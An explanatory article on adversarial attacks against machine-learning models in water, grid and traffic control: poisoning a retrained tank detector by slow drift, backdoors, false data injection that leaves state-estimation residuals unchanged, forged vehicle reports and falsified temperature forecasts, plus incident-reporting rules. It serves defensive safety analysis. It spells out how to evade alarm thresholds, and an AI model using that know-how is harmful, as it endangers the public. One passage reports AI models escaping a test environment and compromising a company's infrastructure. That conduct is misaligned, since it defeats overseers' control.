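# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on AI in critical infrastructure: safety incidents, testing and cost

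## AI in power, water and transport systems, and how it can be attacked

Power grids, water plants and traffic systems run on operational technology (OT), the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers have automated these systems for decades with fixed rules and statistics. More recently they have added machine learning models, which learn from recorded data. Infrastructure AI is any such model whose output informs or controls how an essential service runs.

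An attacker can manipulate these models through their training data or inputs without touching the program itself. This is called an adversarial attack. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later behaves wrongly. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

### A tank and its control loop

One example is a drinking-water tank with its rim at 4.5 metres (the figures are invented). A sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer at the site, starts the pump when the water falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. Engineers call this a control loop because each action changes the water level and the sensor's next measurement picks up the change. The PLC also sends its readings to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects signals from many sites and shows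 them on the screen of an operator, who can override the pump by hand. A database called the historian stores the readings.

An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In this example, the model has learned from two years of the historian's records how the water level varies with the pressure in the outlet pipe, the flow and the state of the pump. Every minute it computes an expected level, and the software subtracts this from the level the sensor reports to get the residual. If the pressure and flow imply a level of 3.6 metres and the sensor reports 3.1, the residual is minus 0.5 metres. An alarm sounds because the engineers set the limit at 0.2 metres in either direction.

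Other services have the same control loop with different parts. At a road junction, the sensor may be a camera or a wire loop under the asphalt. The controller sits in a roadside cabinet and switches the lights, and the operator works in a traffic control room.

### Where the models sit

In December 2025, nine government agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, led the work with ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre within Australia's signals intelligence agency. The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme that ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. The table below uses the same levels and adds the tank.

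| Level | At the tank | AI uses the agencies list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pressure gauge, pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that starts and stops the pump | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | SCADA and the operator's screen | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
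| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | The historian | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, reports | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of plant and office data for threats |

The agencies list potential uses alongside established ones, so the table doesn't show how common each use is. It does roughly show where bad data could get in. A model at level 3 is trained on data from the historian, which the plant owns, but a pre-trained model at level 1 may arrive inside a device, and the owner may never see its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to demand details from vendors about embedded AI, including where the vendor hosts the model, and to keep the ability to turn these features off.

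The level matters less than what can stop a wrong output from reaching the pump. Some models only advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. At the tank, an advising model might propose tonight's pumping schedule, which a person would accept or reject. Other models raise alarms, like the detector above. If one of these misses a problem, the operator has no output to reject. Too many false alarms distract operators and can shut down equipment unnecessarily. A third type of model sends commands itself, such as a new pump speed.

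CISA and ASD's ACSC make a coarser distinction, between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedures, and active AI, which influences control directly. They urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an operator who has followed a model's advice for two years may have stopped checking it. The agencies list this kind of dependence, and the loss of manual skills that comes with it, among the risks.

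### How widely utilities use AI

The best official figures on AI use come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on data from the EU's statistics office. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of companies overall. Transport and storage was among the sectors generally below 12%. These figures count any use of AI, including customer service chatbots, so the share of utilities that use it in plant operations is probably much smaller.

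At power companies in the United States, AI is more mature in some parts of the business than in others. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience* reports that the most mature uses were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, with planning and system design further behind. In *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, a talk for the Electric Power Research Institute, Tuohy (2025) saw good ideas for running the transmission grid but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption". Both findings would make sense if utilities trust AI to look after equipment sooner than they trust it to run the grid.

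Water utilities lag in adopting AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a research survey published in 2023, found that 12 of 49 randomly sampled large US water utilities had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial models. That result is now dated, but a newer American Water Works Association survey, reported in *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), asked about attitudes instead of use. Of its respondents, 56% expected some benefit from generative AI, and 49% said they had no policy governing AI use. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) puts the share of utilities using AI at scale at 2%, but it is a trade white paper that surveyed only 100 professionals.

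A safety engineer would most want to know how many models control equipment without a person in between, but none of these figures measures that.

### Four ways to attack the tank

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

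In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training records. For example, someone with access to the historian could rewrite several months of level readings so that the next version of the tank's model accepts a sensor that reads half a metre low.

An evasion attack changes a model's inputs without changing the model. For example, an attacker could slightly alter the live pressure and flow signals so that the model computes 3.2 metres instead of 3.6. A false reading of 3.1 metres then passes because its residual, the difference from the computed value, is only 0.1 metres.

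A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, doctored records could teach a model to ignore any mismatch that follows two pump starts within a minute. The model works normally at all other times, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the live data, because the attacker must plant the trigger and later set it off. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, and such control is more likely when a company outsources the training.

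False data injection means sending forged measurements that look consistent with one another. For example, an attacker could forge level, pressure and flow readings that all match a tank holding steady at 3 metres while the real tank overflows.

NIST's index of attacks has no entry for false data injection, a term from power and control engineering that overlaps with evasion and poisoning. The term refers to feeding forged signals to a monitoring system, a method that works against any such system, with or without machine learning. The attack is also evasion if the signals fool a trained model, and it is also poisoning if the historian (the database of past plant readings) stores them and a model later learns from them. Test reports from machine-learning and control-engineering teams are therefore likely to use different names for the same attack.

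Attacks from other fields also don't carry over directly, because the false data must be consistent with how the plant behaves. An attacker can change any pixel in an image slightly, but a water level cannot jump a metre in a second, and a pump that is off delivers no flow. NIST reports a similar difficulty with network traffic, where methods built for images produced examples that could not occur in reality. This gives a plant some protection, but only against an attacker who hasn't learned how the process behaves.

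Some attacks do not need access to a network, because anyone can reach the input of a camera in a public street. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a vision model misread the signs.

### Retraining on live data

A model that is never updated becomes less accurate as pumps wear, sensors drift and new housing raises demand, because the old records no longer describe the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to keep refining models with new OT data, which improves precision and reduces false alarms. They also advise operators to include data poisoning in their threat models, which state what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The two recommendations conflict, because retraining on new data gives an attacker a chance to poison the model. NIST describes this problem for models that detect attacks on industrial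 control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an attacker can feed in signals that resemble those of a corrupted sensor during training, and the detector later misses the real attack.

In the tank example, an attacker can do this with small changes. Suppose the engineers retrain the model every month and, for simplicity, that each retraining fully adapts it to the previous month's sensor readings. The attacker first makes the level sensor read 0.1 metres too low. The residual is 0.1, below the limit of 0.2, so no alarm sounds. After retraining, the model treats this offset as normal, and the attacker adds another 0.1 metres each month. In the fifth month the sensor reads 0.5 metres too low, but the residual has never exceeded 0.1. The controller still stops the pump when the sensor shows 4 metres, but the water is then at 4.5 metres, level with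 the rim. Without retraining, the alarm would have sounded in the third month, when the offset reached 0.3 metres.

A sensor that drifts naturally would leave the same records as one whose readings an attacker slowly changes. Retraining is meant to adjust the model for natural drift, so a rule that rejects slow change would defeat its purpose. Distinguishing drift from an attack requires evidence from outside the training data, such as a person's measurement with a measuring stick or readings from a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

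NIST classifies the industrial case as availability poisoning, its term for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance until it is unusable. That label fits the tank example poorly, because the retrained detector would still catch a burst pipe or a dead sensor, and its general accuracy would look fine.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's design and its settings. For the tank, that includes the alarm limit of 0.2 metres. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between these two. For instance, one might know which product the plant bought and have records from a similar plant, but not know this plant's model.

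White-box tests assume that the attacker knows the model in detail. NIST's reason for using them is that they show how a system performs in the worst case. Secrecy is also unreliable protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the real target. NIST reports that such attacks often transfer. Attackers can also query the target itself, and recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacking a water plant this way is probably harder than that figure suggests, because each query is a false reading in a live system and may set off the alarm being probed. Stealing documents looks easier. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that adversaries prize network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information, which stay valuable for years. They also warn that gathering operating data in one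 place for AI gives attackers material for more precise physical damage.

Real attackers may not use the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the model had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which requires no such optimisation. A test that includes only sophisticated attacks would therefore omit the ones most likely to occur.

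### Safety and security

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in a plant than in AI work, where it can cover anything from biased outputs to the loss of human control. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it only for functional safety, which is the protection of people, property and the environment through equipment that works correctly, even when parts of it fail. They use "security" for the protection of information and the systems that hold it. This covers confidentiality (keeping information from those who should not see it), integrity (preventing improper changes) and availability (making sure people can get the information when they need it).

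A forged water-level reading is a breach of data integrity, but it can cause a safety problem, such as an overflowing tank or a town without water pressure. Plants have often assigned data integrity and safety to different departments with different training. An attack on infrastructure AI crosses from one department's field into the other's because the control loop uses the false reading to operate the pump.

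The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because such a model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who acts on it may run equipment in an unsafe state. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, yet their table of uses includes small predictive models in local controllers that help keep equipment in a known safe state. They advise a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation for any process that relies on AI, but they don't say how well a small model of that kind must perform before a plant may rely on it.

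## How a corrupted model causes physical harm

A false reading leads to an injury only through a series of events. An attacker changes some data, and the model gives a wrong output. A controller or a person then acts on that output, or an alarm fails to sound, and the physical process moves into an unsafe state that can hurt someone. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) calls this series the "chain of harm". Hoffmann studied incident reports for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and counts a case as AI harm only if the AI system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage.

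The chain can break at any point, so a fall in a model's accuracy is a poor measure of danger. In the tank example, the attacker's false readings brought the water up to the rim in the fifth month. The water then floods whatever stands beside the tank, unless an overflow pipe just below the rim carries it to a drain, in which case the attack only wastes water.

In another CSET paper, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) say an attacker has to manipulate the process so that it does damage and keep the defenders from stopping it in time. A corrupted model can help with both by commanding a wrong action, hiding a dangerous state, or misleading the people who operate or plan the system. Different safeguards protect against each of these three effects.

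### Commanding the wrong action

A corrupted model can cause physical harm most directly when it controls equipment. For example, if false readings make the pressure in a gas pipeline look low, the controller pumps harder and the real pressure rises.

Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 experiment that used false sensor readings to mislead the controller of a pipeline testbed, a small working plant for research. The researchers trained two models against each other, one producing false readings and the other standing in for the plant's intrusion detector, until the false readings stayed below the alarm threshold. The controller then raised the pressure past safe limits. On a water treatment testbed, the same method changed the chemical dosing and therefore the water quality. The attackers used machine learning, but the controllers were conventional. A learned controller that relied on the same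 readings would have the same weakness, and its response to unusual readings would be harder to predict.

On a real pipeline, a relief valve would also have to fail before the pipe burst. A spring holds this valve shut until the pressure overcomes it. The valve has no network connection, so false data can't affect it. Testbeds that lack such devices can overstate the danger. In another experiment that Cary and Cebul describe, researchers built a model of a water treatment testbed from the records in its historian and used the model to find 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the testbed itself, which had none of the offline mechanical protection that might have stopped them.

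Safety equipment connected to the network is less reliable protection, because an attacker may be able to reach it. It may also read the same sensor as the model, and then one false reading defeats both.

At a road junction, the last safeguard is a monitoring unit in the roadside cabinet. The 2019 conference presentation *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* explains that this unit keeps the lights out of dangerous states even when the controller malfunctions. A programming card inside the unit defines which signals conflict. When the unit detects a malfunction, all the lights should flash red, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual*. A corrupted model can therefore set bad timings, but it can't give a green light to two crossing streams of cars unless the monitor also fails. The likely result is delay, which two studies have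 measured.

### False vehicles at a junction

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on I-SIG, a signal-control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed, and I-SIG uses these messages to decide the order and length of the green lights. In trials at real junctions, I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6%.

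The attacker in the study controls one car, which sends properly signed messages with a false position and speed. In simulation, this raised total delay by as much as 68.1%, leaving the junction 23.4% worse off than without I-SIG. The roadside computer was too slow to plan many steps ahead, so the developers had used a shorter plan, which the last car to arrive could determine entirely. The researchers then filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the traffic and simulated the attack on that traffic. Queues for the left turn spilled over and blocked the other lanes. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

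I-SIG calculates its plan with a conventional optimisation method, not machine learning. A study from October 2026 gives some evidence on whether a learned controller would do better or worse.

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained a traffic-signal controller by reinforcement learning. The controller learned by trial and error from a numerical reward for shorter queues and waits. In a simulation of a real junction in Cologne, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average. The attacker can falsify reports from only one of the junction's four roads, and can add fake vehicles but can't erase real ones. The table gives the average wait under three versions of the attack.

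| How the attacker chooses the false count | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the help of a trained imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| At random | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

The attacker who always reported the maximum knew nothing about the controller, yet did at least as much damage as the one who had trained an imitation of it. An attacker with full access to the real controller, under the same limits, did no better, at 17.0 seconds with ten false vehicles per lane. Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel. The I-SIG result supports this conclusion, since false reports did similar harm there without a learned model. Testers should therefore try the crudest attack first. That may hold only where it is obvious which false reports would do harm,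 as it is here, because reporting more cars on one road gives that road more green time.

A fixed timetable at the same junction gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds, which was longer than the learned controller's average under the heaviest of these attacks. An operator who responded by switching to the timetable would therefore have lengthened the average wait. But the delay was very uneven. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. An ambulance on one of those other roads would have been delayed by more than the average for the whole junction suggests.

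### Hiding a dangerous state

An anomaly detector that misses everything leads to physical harm only if there is also a fault, such as a burst pipe, or a separate attack on the equipment. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who carried out such an attack. They trained a model on the normal data passing between a plant's components and used it to produce false sensor data that fooled a learned detector. Meanwhile, other malicious code changed the process, and operators would have seen nothing unusual on their screens.

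The same researchers also tried the reverse, disturbing the data slightly, which set off many alarms while the process ran as usual. Staff who face such alarms every day will probably turn down the detector's sensitivity or stop responding. Cary and Cebul point to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved no attacker, but where many alarms at once made it harder for operators to understand what was happening.

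For someone to get hurt this way, the simpler alarms must also fail. At the tank, one of these might be a float switch near the rim that tips when the water reaches it. The switch doesn't depend on any model, so it sets off the alarm even if the attacker has made the readings consistent with one another. Fooling the detector removes only one of several safeguards if the plant kept its old alarms, but it may remove the only one if engineers took those alarms out because the new system seemed better.

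### Forged grid measurements

Power grids have a well-studied version of this problem that is older than their use of machine learning. A control room can't measure everything it needs to know, so software estimates the condition of the grid from its meter readings. Engineers call this state estimation. In the simplified form that most of the research uses, the readings z depend on the unknown state x as follows:

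z = Hx + e

Here x is a list of voltage angles, one for each junction in the grid, and e is measurement noise. The matrix H is a table of numbers that follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so usually no x fits them all exactly, and the software calculates the one that fits best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more precise meters. The fitted state x̂ predicts readings of Hx̂, and the residual z − Hx̂ is the difference between the actual readings and those predictions. If the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold, some readings must be bad.

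Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check has a blind spot. Suppose an attacker adds errors a to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is any list of numbers. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the forged readings pass whenever the true ones would have.

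A grid with one unknown and two equally precise meters illustrates this. Let H = (1, 2), so the second meter responds twice as strongly as the first, and let the true state be x = 1. Without noise, the meters read (1, 2). The best-fit estimate of x is (first reading + 2 × second reading) ÷ 5, which gives the true value, 1.

The attacker wants the estimate to be 1.5, so c = 0.5 and a = (0.5, 1). The forged readings are (1.5, 3), which give an estimate of (1.5 + 6) ÷ 5 = 1.5. A state of 1.5 should produce exactly these readings, so the residual is zero.

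If the attacker can reach only the first meter, the readings are (1.5, 2) and the estimate is (1.5 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1.1. A state of 1.1 should give readings of 1.1 and 2.2, so the first meter is 0.4 too high and the second 0.2 too low. The size of this residual is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45, and any threshold below that catches the forgery.

Liu and colleagues show that an attack always exists if the number of meters the attacker controls exceeds the total number of meters minus the number of unknowns. In the example that difference is one, so two meters are enough. Attackers often need far fewer meters than this guarantee requires. In a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, forging the readings of ten meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen part of the estimate.

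The attacker also has to know H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or a fault. Normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations. The proof assumes the simplified equations, which become inaccurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues concede that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

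If the attack does work, its effect depends on how the control room uses the estimate. Staff use it to work out what would happen if, for example, a power station failed. A false estimate could make an overloaded line look safe, so that no one reduces its load. The line still has a protection relay, which measures the current locally and opens a circuit breaker when it gets too high. The line would burn only if the relay also failed. But if the relay works and disconnects the line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also be carrying more than the operators believe.

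### What a learned detector changes

The residual check tests one set of readings at a time, while a learned detector can also compare them with past readings. In the example, a jump from 1 to 1.5 within a minute passes the residual check, but a model trained on a year of readings may flag it because the grid never changed that fast during that year. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, write that machine-learning methods can detect the kind of attack Liu and colleagues described, because such attacks leave persistent patterns over time. Adding a learned detector to the residual check therefore makes the attacker's job harder.

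Small attacks can still go undetected, because some combinations of changes in the grid's state barely affect any meter reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error of 1 in part of the estimate changes the readings by only 0.01, while the meters normally fluctuate by 0.05. Neither kind of check could then tell the forgery from noise. Li and colleagues tested attacks based on this principle in simulations of four standard grids with 14 to 118 junctions. The attacks got past several learned detectors. Li and colleagues also designed a new detector that did better, which prepares the data in a way that preserves the physical relationships between measurements. They describe their attacker as a worst case, with a large store of normal measurements to learn from, and expect the attack to weaken when that data is scarce or inaccurate.

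Replacing the residual check with a learned detector is riskier than using both. Engineers can calculate from H which attacks the residual check misses, but they can find the attacks a learned detector misses only by testing it. Which attacks it misses depends on its training data, which an attacker may have poisoned.

### Misleading an operator or planner

Hoffmann's incident reports suggest that an operator's power to reject a model's advice is a weak safeguard. One concerns an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took to get visas. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who took the test for someone else, and two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. That figure alone should have raised doubts, yet the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government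 cancelled visas as a result. Hoffmann thinks that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, probably played a part.

People have even less chance of catching an error in an emergency. When an attacker makes a grid's voltages unstable, the usual remedy is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. In simulations by Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), cutting off the same customers stopped one attack and made another worse. The model they trained, described in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, uses ten seconds of data to predict which cuts would help.

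About 5% of the cuts that the model labelled safe in testing would have left the grid unstable. No one had tampered with the model, and Tackett and colleagues had already set it to be so cautious that it rejected about a third of the cuts that would have worked. An attacker who could raise that 5% would make the emergency measure itself dangerous, and an operator with seconds to decide could hardly check each recommendation. Tackett and colleagues also allow for an algorithm in place of the operator, in which case the model's recommendations would be close to commands.

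### False temperatures and power cuts

Planners have more time than operators, but each of their decisions affects a whole day. Planners at a grid operator forecast the next day's demand and use the forecast to decide which power stations to start. Demand depends on temperature, and the temperature forecast usually comes from an outside weather service.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested the effect of falsifying those temperatures. They trained three neural networks on Swiss electricity demand from 2015 to 2017. Their attacker doesn't know the networks' internal settings and can change each temperature by at most 4°F (2.2°C). The attacker works out the false temperatures either on a substitute network or by querying the real forecasting system. The attacks raised the average forecast error from under 2% to between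 9% and 13%.

The researchers then fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator started more power stations than necessary. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. When the attacker lowered the forecast, too few stations were running. Over ten weeks of test data, customers lost power on 27% of days when the attacker used the substitute network and on 31% when the attacker used the queries. On more than 85% of days, the running stations couldn't increase their output as fast as demand rose.

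These percentages depend heavily on the reserve, the spare capacity that the operator keeps ready. Chen, Tan and Zhang set it at 3% of forecast demand. Demand in their data was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so the reserve was roughly 200 to 300 megawatts. The false temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. One of the simulated generators could produce 1,500 megawatts, and a grid with enough reserve to replace it would have avoided many of the cuts.

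The team's second study, Chen, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added power lines to the simulation and gave each part of the grid its own forecast. With correct forecasts, no one lost power. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by up to 5°F caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for one location caused cuts on more than 40 days. The cuts happened because the schedule had left too few power stations running, even though the simulated grid had over one and a half times the capacity needed for the yearly peak.

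In both simulations, the operator follows the schedule and never questions the forecast. Real operators would probably notice after a day or two that forecast errors had grown several-fold, or that another weather service's forecast differed. The results therefore better estimate the chance that an attack succeeds on a given day than the number of days of power cuts a long campaign would cause. They also come from small neural networks from 2019, so a utility would have to repeat the experiment on its own forecasting system to get usable figures.

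### The record of real attacks

Cary and Cebul recount the best-known attacks on conventional control systems. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site by changing how fast they spun. In 2016, Russian military hackers caused a short blackout in Kyiv. They also tried to disable protection features in the grid but failed, and the attack did no lasting damage. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They could have caused physical damage, but a mistake in their code made the system shut the plant down safely.

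There is much less evidence for AI. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents when Hoffmann wrote in October 2025. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that caused no real-world harm. Most of the real attacks were attempts to get chatbots to break their own rules. Hoffmann's examples include attacks on a coding assistant and a car's autopilot, but none in which someone poisoned or evaded a model that helps run a power, water or traffic system.

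*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes prototype attacks on machine learning for future nuclear reactors. Some of these attacks made a model misclassify the transients (sudden changes in a reactor's condition) it was supposed to recognise. They were research exercises and involved no operating reactor.

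The lack of a confirmed case in Hoffmann's review is weak evidence that none has happened. The database relies on journalists, who are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a bad demand forecast. A utility might also not recognise an attack, because a poisoned detector that misses a fault looks much like an outdated one, and a falsified temperature looks like a poor weather forecast. Still, the cases that Cary and Cebul recount became public even though the attackers wanted to stay hidden, so if an attack on a model had caused serious physical damage, it would probably have become public too. Small or failed attacks are the most likely to be missing.

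### Whether ordinary intrusion is easier

This record gives sceptics a good argument that attackers who have broken into a plant's control network have little reason to fool a model, because they can often send commands straight to the equipment. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) found a number of security flaws in a networked traffic-signal system in use in the United States. In coordination with the authorities, they used those flaws to take control of the real signals, without needing to deceive any algorithm. Manipulating grid measurements, by contrast, takes access to meters and an up-to-date description of the grid. Cary and Cebul expect that attackers who use machine learning to model a plant will still need industrial expertise, so the technique will help the most capable groups and few others.

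The argument is weaker when the data comes from outside the plant. An attacker who falsifies a weather forecast doesn't have to enter the grid operator's network, and the cars that report to a traffic signal belong to the public. Digital signatures don't solve this, because a genuine car can send validly signed but false information about itself, as in the I-SIG study. The attack can also be simple, as in the Cologne simulation, where the attacker just reported as many cars as possible.

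Attackers who are already inside the network may still want to fool a model to gain time. Operators soon notice that a breaker has opened, and they can close it again. False data can delay the discovery, and Cary and Cebul think long, hidden campaigns may attract advanced attackers for this reason. But ordinary malware can also put false readings on an operator's screen, so corrupting the model helps the attacker only where the model would otherwise have detected the attack.

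A water plant whose model reads only the plant's own wired sensors would therefore probably gain more from fixing ordinary security flaws than from elaborate tests of the model. A grid operator that buys its temperature forecasts can't secure the weather service's computers, so it needs to know how many power stations its own software would leave switched off if the forecasts were wrong by four degrees.

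## When such a failure counts as a safety incident

When false temperature data leaves a grid with too few power stations running, the operator's security staff will probably call the event a cyberattack, and its engineers will call it a safety failure. The label affects which authority is told, how soon, and whether other companies that use the same model find out.

### Harm and intent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could have caused harm but didn't, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

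This wording does not depend on intent. If the drinking-water tank overflows because its anomaly detector has learned to accept a wrong level reading, the overflow is an AI incident whether an attacker altered the readings or the sensor aged.

The main argument for counting attacks on infrastructure AI as safety incidents is that a plant's safeguards should prevent harm whether the cause is a fault or an attack. An overflow pipe is meant to protect the building next door in either case, and if it fails, an engineer will want to know why. The cause is also often unclear at first. A drifting sensor and a slow attack can leave the same records, so if the definition depended on intent, nobody could classify the overflow until the forensic work was finished, and perhaps not even then.

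*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly uses "safety incidents" for a series of events that includes a plain network intrusion. In that intrusion, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. A definition based on a human attacker's intent would be hard to apply to this case, because the intruders were AI models.

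*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that isn't an official OECD statement, argues that safety and security incidents should be treated differently, even if security can be seen as part of safety. To stop an attack from happening again, people need to know how the attacker did it, how easily others could repeat it, and which other products share the weak component. The OECD's reporting framework doesn't collect this information.

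Their example is a camera that recognises faces. If it fails to recognise people with certain features as human, those people may come to harm even though no one has attacked the system. But someone might deliberately change their own features to become invisible to a home security camera. The right response depends on how easy the trick is and how many people know it. A public warning helps everyone else if attackers already know about the weakness, but if few people know, it may be better to keep it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. They also argue that demanding detailed attack documentation for every robot accident would obscure the facts that matter.

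These positions are compatible. The OECD's definition determines whether an event counts as an incident, while the article covers what to record afterwards and who may read it. The article suggests either adding fields for attacks to the common form or handling attacks in a parallel process. It also recommends a clear route for passing safety incidents to security staff, since nobody may know at first whether an incident exposes a vulnerability. A plant also needs a route from security staff to safety staff, because security staff may discover an intrusion long before anyone notices what it did to a model.

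Both positions have trouble with a poisoned model that engineers discover before use. If all security incidents are harm events, this counts as one, although it has harmed nobody. Under the OECD's definition it isn't an incident, even though the attacker succeeded in poisoning the model.

Counting attacks as safety incidents can also distort statistics. Safety engineers estimate how often a valve will fail from how often similar valves have failed. Attacks don't follow such a rate, because an attacker can repeat a successful attack until someone removes the weakness. An incident record should therefore note intent once investigators have established it, even though the classification doesn't depend on intent.

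### What a cyber report would miss

Suppose the water company files the poisoning of its tank detector only as a cyber incident. The security team finds out how the attacker reached the historian, closes the gap, resets the passwords and closes the case. The detector is still running, and it still treats a level sensor that reads half a metre low as normal, so the tank can still overflow. A safety investigation would be more likely to find the problem, because it would start with the overflow and work back through the alarms to the detector and its training data.

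The company that made the model might also never hear about the attack. If it sold the same pre-trained detector to 40 other plants, they would keep using it. A report to a cybersecurity authority may eventually reach those plants, but it will probably describe the intrusion in more detail than the model.

Some attacks, such as the false temperatures and vehicle reports, involve no intrusion into the operator's network, so its security logs contain nothing unusual. EU cybersecurity law defines an incident broadly enough to cover forged data, but the security team would first have to notice the forgery.

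Filing such an event only as a safety incident has drawbacks too. The report might reveal a weakness that other plants haven't yet fixed, and the people who track attackers might not see the report. Where both kinds of harm are possible, the operator should file both reports and cross-reference them.

### The test in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under its Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

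- (a) a death or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

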